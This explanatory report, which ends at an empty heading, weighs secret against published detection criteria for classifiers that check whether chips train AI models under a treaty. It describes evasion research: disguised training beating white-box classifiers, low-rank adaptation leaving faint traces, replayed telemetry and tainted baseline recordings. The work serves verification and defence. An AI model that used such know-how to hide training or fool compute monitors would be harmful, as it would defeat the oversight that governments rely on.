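# Secret or published detection criteria for AI workload classifiers under a treaty

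## What a treaty workload classifier is and which of its parts can be secret

A workload classifier is a program that uses measured signals, such as the power a chip draws and the memory it fills, to determine whether chips are training an AI model, running one, or doing something else. Researchers have proposed using classifiers to verify an international agreement that would limit the training of AI models but allow their use. An inspecting state would measure the inspected state's chips and classify their workloads without reading the code or data on them. The two states would also have to agree on how much the inspected state may know about the classifier. If it knows the exact detection threshold, it can try to train just below it, but it has little reason to accept results from a classifier it knows nothing about.

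### Training and inference

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass) and compare the results with the desired output. They then work back through the model (the backward pass) to compute a gradient for each weight, a number that gives the direction in which to change the weight to reduce the error. They adjust the weights and repeat the cycle with the next batch. A large training run continues this way for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is the use of a finished model. The weights stay fixed, the chips do only forward passes, and text enters and leaves in short pieces called tokens.

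Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, which is why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it a difficult problem to tell them apart at the level of the chip. A classifier has to work from side effects, such as energy use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put a backward pass at roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, and more arithmetic uses more energy.

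Another is traffic between chips. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging gradients, one for each weight. Scher and Thiergart work this through for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model with 405 billion weights. In training, a group of 128 chips has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes for each 6.2-second batch, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. The same group doing inference takes in tokens at about 85 kilobytes per second, some 1.5 million times less. Methods for training over slow connections narrow the gap. If they cut traffic ten-thousandfold, as Scher and Thiergart allow, training still needs about 13 megabytes per second, around 150 times the figure for inference.

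Other differences between training and inference are easier to erase. Inference often keeps chips less busy than training does; Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with 20 and 40 per cent. A cheater could hold its training chips down to 20 per cent and either take twice as long or use twice as many chips. A state that badly wants the model may accept the delay or the extra chips.

### Why limit training, and where the talks stand

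Scher and Thiergart choose to limit large training runs because nobody yet knows how to write a rule against "dangerous AI" directly, and the size of a training run is a rough proxy for danger. American policy has used the same proxy: from October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The surest way to prove that chips are not training is to switch them off, but that would also stop inference, which may be earning money or supporting critical services, and few governments would accept that for long.

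Training is sometimes a poor stand-in for danger, as Scher and Thiergart concede. Using an existing model can also cause harm. If developers came to spend most of their computing on generating synthetic training text with an existing model, most of the computing behind a new model would be inference, which a limit on training would not cover.

Checking matters because, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, since a state that held back alone would fall behind.

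No treaty of this kind is in force. By early December 2026 the United States and China, the pair Scher and Thiergart chiefly have in mind, had got as far as a dialogue and a plan for a warning line. In late September they agreed to open what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

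Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how that understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. None of the steps announced so far limits AI training or places sensors in data centres.

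The accord that six American companies signed with the White House is domestic, and no foreign state inspects anything under it. Its signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Verification between the United States and China is still being researched. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides need more research and testing.

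### How one state would build a classifier for another's chips

Scher and Thiergart describe a default way to build and use a workload classifier. One state runs a wide variety of workloads on chips it can access, labels each run, and records measures such as power draw and network traffic. It then fits a program that maps these measures to a type of workload, and applies the program to chips in another state.

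Rahman and Tajdari have built a classifier along these lines for ordinary Nvidia chips. They offer it as evidence for monitoring built into the chips, one of the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues describe for international agreements on AI. They made 1,404 labelled runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from software that comes with the chips, including power draw, temperature and memory in use. From these readings they computed features such as average power, total energy, and how regularly a reading rises and falls. They then fitted a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees, each a branching list of yes-or-no questions about the features. The forest gives a probability that the chip is training, and a threshold, which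 can be changed without refitting the forest, turns that probability into a verdict. A regulator who fears secret training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a company that rents out chips would set it high to avoid wrongly flagging honest customers.

A treaty changes the conditions in two ways, and both lead Scher and Thiergart to doubt the default approach. First, the inspected state may use different model designs, different software, or chips of its own making. Rahman and Tajdari's runs all come from Nvidia hardware, but Bessent said in an interview reported by AsiaOne that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips open to it while it built up its own. Second, the inspected state may be trying to fool the classifier. It owns the machines and can run any code on them, so Rahman and Tajdari assume a protected hardware mechanism that stops the operator from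 falsifying the readings.

Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors read the code on some of the inspected state's chips for a limited time while they take measurements. This gives the inspectors correctly labelled runs from the same machines they will later have to judge. Afterwards they monitor only the signals and check that these stay close to the signature of an approved workload, which leaves a cheater a narrower range of signals to imitate. The labelled runs become part of the classifier's training data, but they cannot be kept secret from the inspected state, which ran the workloads itself and can record the same signals.

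A classifier's verdict covers some chips for some stretch of time, while the treaty limits whole training runs. To connect the two, inspectors tally the chip-hours they have classified, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. If inspectors can classify enough of a data centre's chip-hours as permitted work, too few remain for a forbidden run.

### The parts that can be secret

States can hide or publish a classifier's features, parameters and threshold separately. The features are what the classifier looks for. The detection criterion is the rule that turns features into a verdict, and it includes the parameters and threshold.

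| Part | In Rahman and Tajdari's classifier | What a cheater gains by knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | Nine readings per chip, once a second | Which physical traces it must disguise |
| Features | Average power, total energy, regularity of the readings and others | Which properties of those traces count |
| Parameters | The questions in 400 decision trees | How the features combine, so that it can compute the score itself |
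| Threshold | A probability of training, set by the user | How close to the line it can go |
| Training data | 1,404 labelled runs | Which disguises the classifier has already met, and material for a copy |
| Schedule of measurements | Readings throughout each run | When nobody is looking, if a treaty measures only some of the time |
| Verdicts | "Training" or "not training" | Whether a particular disguise worked |

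Disclosing some parts of the classifier can reveal others. Anyone who has the parameters can read the features off them, and anyone who has the training data and the fitting method can build a very similar forest. The raw signals are hard to hide because the sensors stand in the inspected state's buildings and, in the schemes that Baker and colleagues describe, both sides vet the monitoring devices first. A threshold is a single number, and a schedule need not exist until the day of the measurement, so both look like the small, replaceable secrets that cryptographers prefer under Kerckhoffs's principle. Verdicts can stay hidden for a time, but a state accused of a violation has to be told.

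Security researchers mark three points on a scale of how much a cheater knows. A black-box cheater knows the treaty's rules, probably the sensors, and at most the verdicts on its own runs, but none of the classifier's inner parts. A cheater with partial knowledge has some of those parts, for example the features without the parameters, and can use them to build a surrogate, a copy of the detector to practise on. A white-box cheater knows the features, the parameters and the threshold, and can work out the verdict on a disguised run before attempting it, but may still not know the schedule. Other writers use the terms more loosely. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, for example, the white-box adversary studied earlier versions of the classifier to find weak spots for the next round.

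### Two claims about secrecy

Scher and Thiergart argue for secrecy in a related classifier, which reads a running model's inputs and outputs and looks for forbidden content. One country would develop it and the other would have to run it. Scher and Thiergart want to hide both the program and its judgements from the country that runs it, to make evasion harder. The same reasoning applies to chip measurements. A cheater who does not know the criterion has to disguise its training against every criterion it thinks plausible, which takes more computing, and it cannot be sure that the disguise has worked. The gain from secrecy has to be large to matter. Scher and Thiergart assume states that would spend billions of dollars on subversion, and they want verification to multiply the cost of a violation by a hundred or more, whereas some disguises might slow training by only 20 per cent.

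The opposing claim is that states will not accept a detector they cannot examine. An inspected state could fear that the device leaks its secrets, or that the criterion is faulty or deliberately designed to incriminate it. Even a well-made criterion produces false alarms (about 3 per cent of non-training runs in Rahman and Tajdari's tests on undisguised workloads), and between rival powers a false alarm is an accusation of breaking a treaty. Scher and Thiergart answer the fear of leaks by pointing out that the inspected state can verify that the classifier sends out only a word or two, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", without seeing how it reached the verdict. That check does not address the fear that the verdict is rigged. The claim that states will refuse such a detector is a forecast, and it has not been tested directly because no two states have tried to agree on one.

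### Each state is inspector and possible cheater

Secrecy is simple in principle when a cloud company monitors its customers, because only the customers might cheat and the company can keep its detection criterion to itself. Under a treaty that binds two states equally, each state inspects the other's chips and could also secretly train on its own.

If the two states design one classifier together and agree to keep its threshold and parameters confidential, companies and third countries will not know those numbers, but both governments will. The officials who use them to inspect the other side work for the same government that might order a forbidden run. Each government could promise to keep its inspectors away from its AI engineers, but the other would have no way to check.

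Each state could instead build its own classifier and keep it secret from the other. This would hide the detection criterion from the state being inspected, but that state could not examine the detector that judges it. Both classifiers would also rely on the same physical facts about training, so each state could use its own as a surrogate for its rival's and learn how to evade it. Alternatively, the states could give the secret parts to a custodian to hold for both, but they would then have to trust the custodian. How much protection secrecy provides in either case depends on how much knowing the criterion improves a cheater's chances.

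## How detection changes when the cheater knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment of June 2026 comes closest to measuring what a cheater gains by knowing the classifier. They played both cheater and detector for five rounds. In each round they designed new ways to disguise training, aimed at the current classifier's weak points, then refitted the classifier with examples of those disguises. In the fifth round, as the cheater, they could also read the classifier's internal rules.

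### How the contest worked

The 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours on nine types of Nvidia chip released since 2020, from a laptop chip to eight-chip data-centre servers. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari split the once-a-second readings into short stretches, usually of 30 seconds, and computed 166 features for each. One random forest separated AI work from everything else, and a second separated training from inference. They left absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed out of the second forest's inputs so that it would learn how the readings change over time rather than the characteristics of particular chips.

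Across the whole collection, the classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the stretches correctly. That figure includes disguised runs, but the classifier had been trained on other runs with the same kinds of disguise. A state that cheats on a treaty would probably use a disguise the inspectors have never seen. Rahman and Tajdari therefore sorted the disguises into 20 families, trained the classifier on everything except one family, and measured how often it caught the missing one. They repeated this for every family.

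The classifier caught an average of 95.2 per cent across the 18 families that the cheater designed without inside access. It caught more than 93 per cent of each of 15 families, but only 59 per cent of the one it detected least often. It did best on the four families that spread training over several chips, catching at least 99.6 per cent of each, because the traffic between chips gave it more evidence.

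### Detection at each level of knowledge

The results depend on what the cheater had seen and on whether the classifier had changed since.

| What the cheater knew | Which classifier judged the run | Disguised training caught |
|---|---|---|
| No inside access | Fitted only to undisguised work | 0 to 100%, depending on the disguise |
| No inside access | Refitted, without examples of this family | 59 to 100%, average 95.2% |
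| Internal rules of the current version | The current version | 6 to 100% |
| Internal rules of the previous version | Refitted, without examples of this family | 43% and 87% (two families) |
| Internal rules of the previous version | Refitted with examples of this family | 100% |

The 6 per cent in the third row is the detection rate for the best white-box disguise. Other disguises from the same round failed completely against the same classifier, so reading the rules did not guarantee success, but a cheater who can read them would use only the disguise that works.

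The range of 43 to 87 per cent is the detection rate against a cheater who knew the fourth-round version of the classifier but had never seen the successor that judged its runs. Under a treaty, that range would apply if the inspecting state replaced the classifier after the cheater had settled on a disguise, and the cheater could not adjust. If the treaty published its classifier and then left it unchanged, the 6 per cent row would be the relevant one.

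The classifier reached the 100 per cent in the last row only after Rahman and Tajdari had given it labelled examples of the disguise, which they could do because they had invented the disguise. An inspecting state would first have to discover it. The state could then reclassify any old readings it had stored, but the forbidden model might already exist by then.

Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box round a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. That comparison suits a company under a national regulator, but a state cheating on a treaty may not need to steal the classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that full knowledge should be the normal assumption between states.

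### What the rates say about the value of secrecy

In the table, a refitted classifier averaged 95 per cent detection against the 18 families without inside access and 65 per cent against the two white-box families. The difference of about 30 percentage points is a flawed estimate of the value of secrecy for several reasons.

The family with 43 per cent detection used low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small fraction of a model's weights and so leaves a fainter trace, whoever designs the disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, met the same difficulty with a detector that used a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip. They tried four disguises, none tailored to the detector's internal rules, and held each out of the fitting data in turn. The detector caught three of the four at least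 99 per cent of the time, but it caught the fourth, which used low-rank adaptation, between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Much of the drop in detection that appears to come from inside knowledge may therefore come from the kind of training. Rahman and Tajdari's other white-box family, which trained the full model, was detected 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for a closely related third-round family designed without inside access.

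The comparison is further complicated because Rahman and Tajdari played both sides. They had built the classifier, so they knew how it worked whatever access they gave the cheater in the first four rounds. A real outsider would know less, which suggests that their figures understate the value of secrecy. On the other hand, they had only a few hundred disguised runs to experiment with and wrote all their disguises with PyTorch, a standard programming toolkit for AI. A state could write lower-level code and try thousands of variants, with or without access to the classifier.

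Rahman and Tajdari also improved the classifier between the white-box attack and the retest, adding new features and more examples of ordinary inference. The rise in the worst result from 6 to 43 per cent therefore combines the effects of changing a known classifier and building a better one. Both white-box families ran on single chips, whereas large training runs use thousands. The classifier did better on groups of chips, but nobody tested it there against a cheater with inside access.

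A clean measurement of how much knowing the rules helps a cheater would need two teams with the same time, chips and skill to attack the same classifier, with only one team allowed to read its rules. No published study has done this. Rahman and Tajdari also leave open the more basic question of whether repeated white-box rounds would eventually produce a classifier that resists such attacks, or whether a cheater with full access can always find another way to evade it.

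Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that keeping the latest version of the classifier secret seems to help, at least while the secrecy lasts. A cheater who can see the current classifier can sometimes defeat it almost completely, and refitting the classifier removes a good part of that advantage.

### The cost of computing gradients

According to Rahman and Tajdari, energy use would still help inspectors even if the cheater knew everything about the classifier. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times the energy of running the model on it, because of the extra arithmetic in the backward pass. A cheater can move that energy use around in time or train less, but cannot compute the gradients without using energy. Rahman and Tajdari expect features based on energy to matter more as cheaters learn to defeat the others, though they call this speculation.

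The argument limits how much training a chip can have done. It can't identify training by itself, because a chip that serves three times as many tokens also uses three times the energy. An inspector would have to know how much permitted work the chip had actually done. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of inference and other non-training work on one type of chip. In 101 of them, or 35 per cent, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell inside the range for training. Their classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time, which a cheater has more freedom to reshape.

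### Readings that cannot be forged

All of these rates depend on the protected hardware that Rahman and Tajdari assume. That hardware would need a counter-reading path that the operator cannot alter, a signed channel that prevents substituted or replayed readings, and a secure start-up that keeps the operator from swapping the monitoring program for a permissive one. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for a follow-up project, acknowledges that weaknesses in Nvidia's software libraries or the operating system could let a cheater insert false readings.

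Without protection against replayed readings, keeping the criterion secret would not help the inspecting state. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could replay readings from an authorised workload while running a hidden one, and that refitting the classifier would not reveal it. The operator could do this without knowing any of the classifier's features or thresholds.

Outside sensors offer a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari put a power meter at the wall socket of a desktop computer during 49 of their workloads. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its AI chip reported. Under four of the disguise families, the difference was 180 to 230 watts because the disguises kept the main processor busy, and the AI chip's counters did not show that activity.

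### Later tests with outside sensors

Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited others to break it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on it or a replication of their experiment. Researchers have instead built other detectors that rely on sensors outside the operator's control.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume the cheater knows the detector, its parameters, its threshold and the power meter's specification, but not the random noise in the meter. Their detector looks for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and a quieter phase of exchanging gradients, and tracks that rhythm as it drifts. They tested it on simulated power data for a whole data centre, so the results depend on how well the simulation matches a real one.

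When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs in a five-minute observation, with false alarms in 1 per cent of permitted ones. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight disguises at various strengths, and the detector still caught at least 95 per cent of training runs in 43 of the 46 settings. The strongest form of one disguise, however, hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute observations.

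A long run gives the inspectors many such observations. Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence over a simulated day, allowing one false alarm in a thousand permitted runs, and caught 87 per cent of 200 runs with the strongest disguise. For 25 of the 200, the evidence did not grow on average, so more days of watching would not have helped. The 200 runs were random draws from the simulation, but a cheater who had the detector could simulate its own run first and go ahead only if the evidence against it would not grow.

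Kimpson and colleagues also identify a part of their detector worth keeping secret, a list of the regular rhythms that some data-centre equipment produces on its own. Inspectors could avoid false alarms by ignoring any signal that matches the list, but an operator who knew the list could try to make its training match an entry.

A detector can also fail when nothing about it has leaked. Kimpson (2026) found this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip. He rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published design, and it did well on recordings made to that design. But at the threshold he set, it caught only 0.6 per cent of one hidden training run that nobody had tailored to it. He also tested the two finished classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had released, at their default threshold. The one fitted without disguised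 workloads missed the run too. The one fitted with them caught it, but flagged every stretch of prompt reading, an ordinary part of inference, as training. Kimpson's recordings differ from theirs in several ways, so these results don't rank the detectors fairly, but they do show that a poor match between a classifier and the workloads it is used on can matter as much as anything a cheater knows.

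Kimpson's alternative, which follows an idea from Scher and Thiergart, records approved work on the inspected chip and raises an alarm at anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches with hidden training, without any prior examples of training. It also found all 188 short training episodes that Kimpson had hidden in a day of permitted work, typically within three seconds.

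The margin was thin, though. The detector's alarm threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that came closest to passing never scored below 0.658. A cheater who knew the score and the threshold would know how small a change was needed to pass, and Kimpson did not test a cheater who adapts. The recordings of approved work used to set the threshold are another weak point. When he mixed training into them, a share of about 5 per cent was enough to make the detector miss that same run entirely, with no extra alarms on permitted work. Inspectors would have to make sure that the operator could not train during the recording sessions.

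### What a disguise costs the cheater

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the remaining disguises add too much overhead to be workable for the largest training runs, but they did not measure that overhead and leave it for future work. Scher and Thiergart's example of a cheater who keeps its chips half as busy as usual gives a first idea of the overhead. A three-month run would take six months or need twice the chips.

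Measured overheads fall in a similar range. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, depending on the disguise and the model, so a run takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The strongest disguise against Kimpson and colleagues' detector did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from each piece of text, so it needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality, or 81 per cent more after they tuned the training settings to suit the disguise. A weaker disguise needed 267 per cent more. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest models, and do not know whether the overhead would be the same at full scale.

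These costs are far below the hundredfold increase that Scher and Thiergart want verification to impose. A company training a model for profit might give up if the run took twice as long, but the LessWrong reply points out that actors with other motives can pay and wait. The states that Scher and Thiergart have in mind could do the same.

A slower run is monitored for longer, which gives inspectors more chances to catch it. The extra time helps only if each observation adds some evidence, and in one in eight of Kimpson and colleagues' best-disguised runs, the observations added none.

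## Kerckhoffs's principle and what can serve as a detector's key

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs (1883) set six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that an army should be able to lose the cipher system to the enemy without harm. The third was that correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. The modern form of the principle, given in Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon worked from the same assumption in *Communication theory of secrecy systems* (1949), and his version is usually shortened to "the enemy knows the system".

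Both men told designers what to assume, but did not tell them to publish their designs. An army can keep its cipher machine secret and still choose one that would stay secure if captured. Two states could likewise require a classifier that works against a cheater with white-box access, then decide separately how much of it to disclose.

### Why a cipher can meet the requirement

A simple substitution cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another. It has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. If the sender picks one at random, an eavesdropper who knows how the cipher works has no reason to favor any key. But the eavesdropper can work out the key from a few lines of intercepted text, because the substitutes for common letters appear just as often as the letters they replace. Modern ciphers don't have this weakness. The design of the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government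 published in 2001, is publicly available. Its keys have at least 128 random binary digits, which gives at least 3 × 10^38 possibilities, and nobody has published a practical way to find the key without searching through them.

Keys like these are small, random and easy to replace. A correspondent who loses one draws another, and the old key gives no information about the new one. This works only because almost any random string makes a good key. A classifier's parameters can't be replaced this way, since a random set would almost always be useless.

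A cheater also has an easier task than an eavesdropper, who needs the exact key to read a message. The cheater only needs a disguise that works against whatever key the inspectors hold. A detector's protection therefore depends on the share of possible keys that would expose the cheater's best disguise, rather than on the number of possible keys.

### Three candidates for a classifier's key

The parameters are the obvious candidate for the key, since a white-box cheater reads them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest, and the training data determine the shape of its decision trees. Each tree is fitted to a different random sample of that data, but the forest averages its trees, so the choice of samples hardly affects the verdict. If an inspecting state refitted the forest to the same data with new random numbers, it would get nearly the same detector, and a thief's copy from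 last year would still closely match it.

Changing a detector's parameters substantially requires new labelled runs, new features or both, followed by new false-alarm tests. Rahman and Tajdari's refit after their white-box round suggests that replacing the parameters has some value, but each new version takes a lot of work and keeps much of the previous one.

The threshold is small enough to be a key, and inspectors could draw it at random for each audit. If they drew it uniformly between 0.3 and 0.6, a cheater whose disguised run scores 0.4 would be flagged in a third of audits, but one whose run scores below 0.3 would never be caught. The random draw forces cheaters to leave a wider margin, but it also leads to more accusations against honest workloads with middling scores.

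A second candidate is a random choice of features from a public pool. If inspectors drew 20 of Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features for each audit, there would be about 3 × 10^25 possible draws, close to the number of keys in the substitution cipher. Both states could examine every feature in the pool beforehand and measure how often typical draws raise false alarms on their own permitted work.

The large number of possible draws overstates the scheme's security, however, because many of the features measure the same few physical facts. A disguise that smooths out a chip's power consumption will spoil dozens of them at once. A cheater who knows the pool can simulate thousands of draws and keep the disguise that passes most often. If that disguise fails one draw in ten, 22 audits of the run with independent draws would catch it with a probability of about 90 per cent. If it passes every draw,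 more audits would not help. Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. At a rate of 1 per cent per audit, an honest operator has a 20 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 22 audits. Using 20 features instead of 166 would probably also make each audit less likely to catch a cheater who uses no disguise. Nobody appears to have tested random feature draws on AI workloads, so the share of draws that a good disguise can pass is unknown.

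The last candidate is the schedule and sampling of measurements, meaning when inspectors measure, on which chips, and which recorded readings they examine. It closely resembles a cipher key because a random number generator can make the choice, every choice is about as good as any other, and a choice that leaks after its audit does not help anyone predict the next one.

| Candidate | Can inspectors draw it at random? | Cost of replacing it | What an old copy gives a cheater |
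|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No, they come from fitting | New labelled runs and new tests | Most of the next version |
| Features from a public pool | Yes | A new draw | Nothing about the next draw, but a disguise that passed most draws will still pass most |
| Schedule and sampling | Yes | A new draw | Nothing, if the draws are independent |

### Secret draws for each audit

The LessWrong reply that treats white-box knowledge as normal proposes publishing the measured quantities and the algorithm while keeping the measurement schedule and the choice of samples secret. Inspectors would set a new schedule and choose new samples for every audit.

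*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, working draft, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes a way to draw the random sample for an audit after the computation has run. Devices at the edge of a group of chips copy all traffic in and out. They send the inspecting state only hashes, short fingerprints that stop matching if anyone alters the data, and the operator keeps the data itself. At any later time the inspecting state can pick hashes at random. The operator must then feed the matching data into isolated computers inside its own data centre. These computers repeat the declared computation, check it against the treaty's rules and output only a brief result. An operator who cannot produce data to match a hash fails the audit.

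Under this arrangement, the secret does not yet exist when the operator decides whether to cheat, so no spy can steal it. Inspectors can also run newer software on old records, so a cheater would have to evade programs nobody has written yet.

If a share p of the records breaks the rules and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Cankaya calculates that 300 checks have a 95.1 per cent chance of finding a violation if 1 per cent of the records break the rules. If only 0.1 per cent do, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors need 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

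These figures hold only if a check never misses a violation. Repeating a declared computation comes fairly close to that, since the result either matches the record or does not, although Cankaya warns that technical faults could also produce mismatches. A workload classifier is much less reliable. Suppose 1 per cent of the records hold forbidden training and the classifier recognises only 6 per cent of it, which was Rahman and Tajdari's worst white-box result. The chance that 300 checks catch anything then drops from 95 to about 16 per cent. With the 43 per cent that they reached after refitting, it is about 72 per cent. Even these figures are too high, because they are calculated as if each miss were independent, whereas a disguise that works once will often work every time.

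At Rahman and Tajdari's false alarm rate of about 3 per cent, 300 checks on a wholly honest state would produce about nine false alarms, so inspectors could not treat a single alarm as proof. Secret sampling keeps a cheater from complying only during checks, but it does not help if the cheater has learned to pass the classifier at any time.

### A public limit with a predictable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how an operator can evade a limit when it knows when the test takes place. The American limit on nitrogen oxides was public, and so was the laboratory procedure, in which a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, software in the cars recognised the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the full emission controls during the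 test and cut them back on the road, where emissions reached 10 to 40 times the permitted level.

Engineers at West Virginia University had found the gap by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. On 25 September 2015, a week after its notice, the EPA wrote to car manufacturers saying it might test any vehicle under any driving conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. The limit and the standard laboratory test stayed public, but the agency declined to tell manufacturers what the additional tests would be.

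A treaty that had inspectors switch on their sensors at fixed times would invite the same trick, and an operator might notice even an unannounced measurement if it required a visit or a change in the equipment. Drawing samples from records that the operator has already committed to gives the operator nothing to notice. The comparison with cars is limited, however, because the engineers' road tests measured nitrogen oxides, which the law restricts, while a workload classifier infers training from side effects. A disguise that runs all day can therefore still fool a surprise measurement.

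### The case for publishing the rest

The West Virginia engineers could expose Volkswagen because the limit was public and anyone could get a car and drive it. Security researchers argue for openness in general from experience like this. Designers of anything complex miss flaws. If outsiders can examine the design, some will find the flaws, and the honest ones will report them so the owner can fix them. Hiding the design discourages honest searchers while hostile ones persist, so the enemy learns of the flaws first. Secrecy may also make owners careless, since nobody can see their mistakes.

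Until recently this argument rested mostly on professional experience. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models the part about honest and hostile searchers as a game. Each searcher picks one system to examine, or none. An open system costs nothing to examine, and a closed one costs k. When several searchers choose the same system, each one's chance of finding the flaw first depends on their skill relative to the others'. A hostile searcher gains more from success than an honest one, because criminals pay more for a flaw than the system's owner does.

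A searcher will choose the closed system only if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds the cost. Suppose the cost is 2 and winning is worth 10 to a hostile searcher and 3 to an honest one. The hostile searcher will switch to the closed system if it raises the chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points, while the honest one needs more than 67. Closed systems therefore attract a larger share of hostile searchers, and the first person to break one is more likely to be hostile. Park and Park prove this for two searchers, provided the hostile searcher's reward is at least twice the cost. When the cost is higher, there may be nobody examining the closed system, and the result no longer holds.

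The result becomes stronger with many systems and an uncertain number of searchers. Once there are enough searchers, hostile ones are more likely to be first into any closed system than into any open one, and the reverse holds for honest ones. If a fifth of searchers are hostile, Park and Park's deliberately cautious estimates of the number needed range from 6 to 4,303. The highest is for a case in which closed systems are hard to examine, skill varies widely, and honest and hostile searchers have almost the same motivation.

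### How well a treaty fits the model

Fewer outsiders would look for flaws in a treaty classifier than in commercial software. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is relatively easy for outsiders to test, because it works on ordinary Nvidia chips and anyone who owns one can attack it. No one has published an attack on it so far, which may mean that it is hard to defeat or that hardly anyone has tried. Almost no one except the two governments and a few laboratories could test a detector that depends on sensors around a data centre, or on Chinese chips that few foreigners can buy.

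Most of the searching would then fall to the two states. Each would have a reason to report a flaw, since that stops the rival from using it, and a reason to keep it secret, since that preserves the option to cheat. Park and Park show that their game also covers searchers who choose between reporting and exploiting according to the payoff, which describes states well. Their main result, however, needs a substantial number of searchers who act separately, and two governments are too few. A government that found a flaw while still undecided about compliance might also wait before reporting or exploiting it.

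Flaws are also harder to repair under a treaty. Park and Park's game does not cover what happens after a flaw is discovered. A software company can issue a correction on its own, but two states would have to agree on any change to a shared classifier, and the one that benefited from the flaw could drag out the talks. Some flaws may not be repairable. If low-rank adaptation leaves a fainter trace on every sensor, publishing that fact informs cheaters but gives inspectors little to fix.

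The treaty most resembles the game in the cost of entry. Scher and Thiergart assume a state would spend billions of dollars on subversion, and the cost of studying a closed detector is small by comparison. For a university group it may be prohibitive. Secrecy would thus keep away the people most likely to report a flaw, while the rival state could still study the detector. Park and Park reach their conclusion by assuming that closed systems are not impenetrable, and it would not follow if the rival could not pay to get in.

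The LessWrong reply makes a case for openness that doesn't depend on outsiders. It argues that rival states require a detector that each can inspect and verify for itself. Inspection shows a state how the detector works, so every potential cheater is a white-box cheater from the day the treaty begins. Inspectors then have to rely on physical traces that take real computation to fake. This reasoning is sound if inspecting a detector means reading all of it, but states might accept less, such as trying the detector on their own workloads or letting a custodian examine it. No negotiation has yet shown what they would accept. The reply also concedes that nobody has built a complete verifier that is both robust against cheaters and open to audit by both sides.

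### The case for hiding more

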